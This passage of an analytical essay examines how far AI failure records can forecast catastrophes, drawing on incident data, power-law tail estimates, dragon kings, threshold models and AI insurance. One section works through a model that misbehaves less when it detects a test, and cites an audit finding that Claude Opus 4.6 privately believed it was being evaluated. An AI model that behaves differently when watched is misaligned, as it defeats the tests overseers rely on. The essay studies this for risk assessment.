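*Compound AI System Reliability* sorts 150 incidents into 23 types of failure, and outdated or mismatched indexes account for 10.7% of the incidents. But the study included only incidents that had a documented root cause and had either affected users or alerted staff. The 10.7% is therefore a share of explained incidents, and it doesn't measure how often an index goes wrong or how many failures went unexplained.

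If faults act separately and rarely coincide, the expected number of incidents in $N$ tasks is

$$N\sum_i r_i q_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the rate at which fault $i$ occurs and $q_i$ is the probability that it leads to an incident. Root-cause analysis helps to identify the faults. Engineers can estimate $q_i$ by introducing a fault on purpose, and the study did something similar when it ran each of 23 faults 100 times in a test system to measure how far the damage spread. To find $r_i$, however, someone has to count how often the fault occurs in normal use, including the times when it does no harm. In the data-leak example, this means finding out how many agents met hidden instructions. The number that ignored them is just as important for estimating $q_i$.

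The sum is also wrong when faults interact. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem together. Testing each change separately could have put every $q_i$ near zero, and therefore the forecast too.

The Waymo car that hit a utility pole shows how large the error can be. That type of collision required four conditions at once. Suppose each condition holds in one pull-over manoeuvre in 100. If they were independent, all four would coincide once in 100 million manoeuvres. But suppose one manoeuvre in 1,000 takes place in an alley where each condition holds half the time. All four would then coincide about once in 16,000 manoeuvres. Investigators who understood each condition perfectly but assumed the four were independent could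 still underestimate how often they coincide by a factor of more than 6,000.

### When a failure rate stops applying

Aggregate data can give a good estimate of a failure rate while conditions stay the same, and knowledge of the mechanism helps to identify which conditions matter. Before the company rebuilt its search index, its records could have accurately shown that the system rarely gave bad answers. An engineer who knew that the index and the questions had to use the same embedding model could have predicted that the old rate would no longer apply. The company could have learned this from its records alone only after enough bad answers had accumulated.

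A model that behaves better when it detects a test creates a similar problem. Suppose it misbehaves in one in 1,000 situations that it classifies as real, never misbehaves in those it classifies as tests, and correctly classifies 99% of tests. In 10,000 tests, it would classify only about 100 as real, so there is about a 90% chance that the tests would show no misbehaviour. Ten thousand clean results would normally rule out a failure rate above about 0.03%, but this model's failure rate in real use is 0.1%.

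Looking inside the model could reveal which tests to discount. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations in words, and a third to reconstruct the activations from the description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

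With such a tool, the tester in the example could set aside the 9,900 tests that the model had recognised. The remaining 100 clean results would rule out only failure rates above about 3%, a much weaker but better justified assurance. Those 100 tests might still differ from real use in other ways. The tool's descriptions can also be wrong, because its training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Before relying on the tool, a tester would need to count how often it misses signs of recognition in models already known to recognise tests.

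## Can the record of small AI failures give the probability of a catastrophe?

The record of small AI failures can't give the probability of a catastrophe on its own. No AI failure has killed a million people, so nobody can estimate the probability of such a disaster by counting past ones. One alternative is to fit a power law to smaller disasters and extrapolate, but data on small failures can't show whether large ones would come from the same process, and a slight error in the tail index can change the estimate a thousandfold.

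### An argument from war deaths

Vasco Grilo and Michael Dickens, who both research where donations do the most good, argued about this in an online discussion. Dickens had offered two off-the-cuff guesses: a 30% chance that AI causes human extinction, and perhaps a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. Grilo multiplied them to get a 6% chance of extinction in the next ten years. Grilo then took a tail index of 1.6 from published studies of battle deaths per war. With that index, the chance that a disaster above a given size is more than ten times that size is

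$$10^{-1.6} \approx 2.5\%.$$

If, as the power law predicts, only 2.51% of the disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity kill everyone, then a 6% chance of extinction implies a 239% chance (0.06/0.0251) of losing at least a tenth. No probability can exceed 100%, so something in the argument must be wrong. Dickens thought it was the power law, while Grilo thought it was the 6% and put the risk of extinction over ten years below one in a million.

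The tail index also seems to be wrong. Studies of war deaths usually report the density exponent α, which is one more than the tail index, and the 1.6 is an average of such exponents, so the tail index would be 0.6. Figures from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller support this reading. Braumoeller gave any new war a 1 in 200 chance of being at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. If the smaller of these wars kills 130 million people, the larger is about 60 times as deadly, and Braumoeller's figures make it 17 times as rare. A tail index of 0.6 would make it about 12 times as rare, and an index of 1.6 about 700 times.

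| Tail index | Share of disasters more than ten times a given size | Chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity, if extinction has a 6% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2.5% | 239% |
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 24% |

With an index of 0.6, the contradiction disappears, but the power law would still imply an 18% chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone. That is far above Dickens's estimate of roughly one in a thousand for an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth. In the scenario Dickens considered most likely, superintelligent AI kills either everyone or nobody, so there would be no smaller versions of the worst disaster to count. Dickens thought power laws suit mixtures of many kinds of disaster better than they suit this kind alone.

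Dickens also objected that a power law shouldn't settle the matter even for someone who trusts it. Grilo had separately fitted one to forecasts of small AI catastrophes and estimated a 0.004% chance of extinction from an AI malfunction before 2100. Suppose we are 99% confident in that model and give the remaining 1% to a model in which the chance is 30%. The combined probability is

$$0.99 \times 0.004\% + 0.01 \times 30\% \approx 0.3\%,$$

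which is about 76 times Grilo's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the model we think is probably wrong. So a power law can't make the risk tiny unless we are almost certain that it applies. But this doesn't establish a risk of 0.3% either, because the result is proportional to the 1%, and someone has to give a reason for that number.

### Five orders of magnitude

Suppose AI failures that kill at least ten people happen ten times a year, and we want to know how often one will kill at least a million. A million is five orders of magnitude more than ten, so with a tail index of $t$ the yearly rate is $10 \times 10^{-5t}$.

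| Tail index | A failure that kills at least a million happens once in |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,000 years |
| 1.0 | 10,000 years |
| 1.2 | 100,000 years |
| 1.6 | 10 million years |

Each change of 0.2 in the index changes the estimated frequency of a catastrophe by a factor of ten. If we estimated an index of 1 from 50 failures, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.72 to 1.28, so the frequency could be anything from once in 400 years to once in 240,000 years. With 1,000 failures, the range would narrow to between once in 5,000 years and once in 20,000 years, but only if the power law held exactly.

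Dickens pointed out that uncertainty about the index also raises the expected risk. If 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 are equally likely, the average rate is one such failure in 2,700 years rather than one in 10,000, because the heaviest tail contributes most of the average.

Estimates from real data can be even less stable. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo took yearly conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000 as a share of world population, fitted power laws to different parts of the tail, and extended each to the death of everyone. The fit to the deadliest 48% of years put the risk of extinction at about 0.012% a year, while the fit to only the 32 deadliest years put it at about 9 in a trillion, or 14 million times lower. These results imply a tail index that rises from about 1 to more than 4.

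Grilo prefers the lower estimate because the deadliest years are closest to the event in question, and considers 32 of them a large enough sample. But they provide less evidence than 32 independent observations would, because the worst years fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War, and deaths in one year of a war are closely related to deaths in the next. Which years rank as the worst also depends on a correction for missing records. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, guessed that they include only 3% to 5% of deaths in 1400 and perhaps 10% around 1700, and called this little better than a wild guess. The correction multiplies recorded deaths in the 1620s by about twelve. Without it, the worst years are those of the two world wars.

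The tail starts to steepen when wars kill about 0.1% of humanity in a year. Grilo attributes this to the fact that a war can't kill more people than there are, but that limit is a thousand times higher and would hardly affect the tail at 0.1%. Something else may limit wars, such as the difficulty of supplying huge armies, and that limit would depend on technology. Nuclear weapons existed for only about 55 of the 601 years, so most of the record covers wars fought without a comparable way to kill so many people at once.

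Pandemics raise similar problems. A commenter on *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* found that a power law with a cutoff fitted the historical data well and gave much lower probabilities for extreme cases. The commenter also noted that the worst pandemics last several years, so the risk in a single year may be the wrong quantity to calculate.

### Do past disasters resemble future ones?

A broader historical record depends less on one kind of disaster. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counted 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, or about a 2% chance per year. All were epidemics, wars or famines. The fitted curve gives 0.2% per year for events that kill at least 10%, a tenfold drop that corresponds to a tail index of 1. The curve already fails for smaller disasters, giving a 20% yearly chance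 of one that kills at least 0.1%, whereas the historical rate is 8%. Missing records may account for some of the gap.

Steinhardt thinks base rates are useful even if the future will be different, because they make people say exactly what has changed. Many new technologies have appeared since 1500 without directly causing a catastrophe on this scale, so newness alone doesn't put AI far above the base rate. But AI shares features with things that did cause catastrophes. It can copy itself and adapt, as a pathogen can, and groups of AI systems could coordinate and seek power, as armies do. These similarities are a reason to take the risk seriously, but nobody knows how often a system with these features would cause a disaster.

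For AI, even the recent past may be a poor guide. Wang couldn't predict severe errors on hard questions from mild errors on easy ones, even though the models stayed the same. But a forecast of catastrophe also has to cover models that don't exist yet. Some failures require an ability that earlier models lacked. For example, until a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, a record of its failures can't include a cyberattack that requires this ability.

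### Dragon kings

Even if conditions stay the same, the largest events may have a different cause from the rest. The physicist Didier Sornette named such events dragon kings in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009). He chose "king" because some monarchs are far richer than the power law for their subjects' wealth would predict, and "dragon" because a dragon is a different kind of animal from the others.

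The competing view is that a great earthquake is just a small one that kept growing. *Prediction* (2010) explains that it would then differ from other earthquakes only in size, so nobody could have identified it in advance. If a great earthquake is instead a dragon king, the process that produces it may leave signs beforehand. *Dragon-kings* (2012) suggests looking for these signs in the timing and location of smaller events, which a list of sizes leaves out.

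Some of the evidence for dragon kings comes from financial markets. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) reports that when researchers fit a curve to 99% of drawdowns (runs of losses), the most extreme drawdowns lie far above it. Other proposed examples include ruptures in materials and epileptic seizures. But *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) warns that dragon kings are hard to distinguish from ordinary large events and that the evidence is inconclusive in several cases. Sornette also says that no single method can identify them.

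None of this evidence concerns AI, but an invented example shows what a dragon king would do to a forecast. Suppose ordinary AI failures cost at least $1,000 and follow a power law with a tail index of 1, but one failure in 100,000 is of a different kind and costs $100 billion. The power law puts the chance of a failure that costly at one in 100 million, which is 1,000 times too low. A database of 10,000 failures would have a 90% chance of containing none of the second kind, and the power law would then fit it very well. Dickens's all-or-nothing disaster would be an extreme case of this.

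### A jump at a threshold

A sudden change in an AI system's behaviour could produce failures of a different kind. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models this with a quantity $c$ that varies at random, such as computing power or the strength of an attack. The system is safe while $c$ is below a threshold $c_0$. Above the threshold, it jumps to a new state and causes a loss $Y$. Perrier argues that limiting the chance of an enormous loss amounts to limiting the chance of crossing the threshold, and that the losses can have a power-law tail.

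The power law depends on what happens just past the threshold. Suppose the loss is greatest there and shrinks as $(c-c_0)^{-m}$ further on. It exceeds a large value $y$ only if $c - c_0$ is between zero and $y^{-1/m}$, so

$$P(Y>y) \approx f(c_0)\,y^{-1/m},$$

where $f(c_0)$ is the probability density of $c$ at the threshold. This is a power law with a tail index of $1/m$, even if $c$ itself follows a bell curve. But it also means that a system barely past the threshold does more harm than one far beyond it, which is a strange assumption about AI.

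Perrier's own example conflicts with the theorem, which assumes that the loss becomes unbounded at the threshold itself. The example uses the potential $x^3 - cx$, whose stable state is at $x = \sqrt{c/3}$. The threshold is at $c = 0$, and the state grows gradually from zero as $c$ rises above it, so an enormous loss requires $c$ to go far past the threshold. If $c$ follows a bell curve, and the loss is proportional to $x$ or to its square, the losses have a thin tail.

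Perrier calls this a toy model, does not test it on AI data, and does not specify what $c$ would measure in a real system. The model is not evidence that AI has such a threshold, but it helps explain why a good safety record might not rule one out. If every system so far has stayed below the threshold, their failures could look the same as they would if no threshold existed.

*The curve of AI death* treats this kind of argument as too speculative to justify abandoning the power law. It accepts that AI deaths may be more concentrated in extreme events than deaths from other disasters, but doubts that the death toll will jump from a few accidents to all of humanity. It proposes prediction markets on AI disasters of different sizes, since people can collect their winnings after a medium-sized disaster but not after extinction.

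Such disasters would help test the two views. If the tail index is 1, ten disasters should each kill at least 100,000 people for every one that kills at least a million. Disasters in about that ratio would support the power law. An absence of medium-sized disasters would be harder to interpret, because the risk could be low or the worst AI disasters could have no smaller versions.

### What insurers do about the tail

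Insurers have to decide what to cover before anyone settles this dispute. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* claims that AI incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use while the largest losses grow. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the incident analysis, and many co-authors work for insurers or brokers, including QBE, Generali and Aon. These firms stand to gain if more companies buy AI insurance. The claim suits them because rarer incidents make AI look insurable and larger losses make insurance look necessary.

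The evidence for the first half is a comparison of two indices. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting value and the use index rose to 19 times, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. Leaving out any one data series gives a fall of between 69% and 89%. But the incident index mixes reported harms and lawsuits with actions that OpenAI and Anthropic took against users and content, some of which prevented harm. There are also only three yearly values, and the report calls the data too noisy for strong conclusions. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per message fell by just 12% from 2024 to 2025.

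The second half rests on a few striking cases. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, alleging that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. The report predicts that some wrongful-death lawsuits will settle for similar amounts. However, if the tail index is 1, a 3.8-fold increase in incidents would by itself make the typical largest loss 3.8 times as large. The cases suggest a much bigger increase, but they are selected examples and don't measure the tail.

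If both trends are real, counting small failures could be badly misleading. Suppose incidents per use fall by 80% while the tail index drops from 1.5 to 1. The share of incidents more than 10,000 times the minimum size would rise from one in a million to one in 10,000. Incidents that large would become 20 times as frequent per use, but a company that only counted incidents would see a large improvement.

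Insurers also worry about many policyholders losing money at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If their failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million a year. Suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance per year that a defect in a shared model causes all of them to lose $1 million. Each business's risk rises only from 1% to about 1.1%, which would be very hard to detect in claims data, but the insurer could lose $1 billion in a single year.

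*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither explicitly covered nor excluded it. Insurers have begun to add exclusions. Where they manage the risk of simultaneous losses, they mainly exclude widespread failures at model providers and cap cover at tens of millions of dollars. The report predicts that private insurers will offer limited cover for catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that.

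For larger disasters, it suggests sharing the cost between insurers, AI companies and governments, as the United States does for nuclear accidents. Private insurers there pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. This arrangement determines who pays even if no one knows the exact probability of the worst accident.

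The report also argues that nuclear insurers priced accidents accurately by the 1970s despite having very little loss data, partly because they employed engineers and inspected plants. For AI it recommends audits, tests of individual systems and models of specific catastrophes, because past claims go out of date quickly. Inspections of AI systems may go out of date too. A reactor changes little from year to year, but the report estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so an agent could be doing very different work before its annual policy expires.
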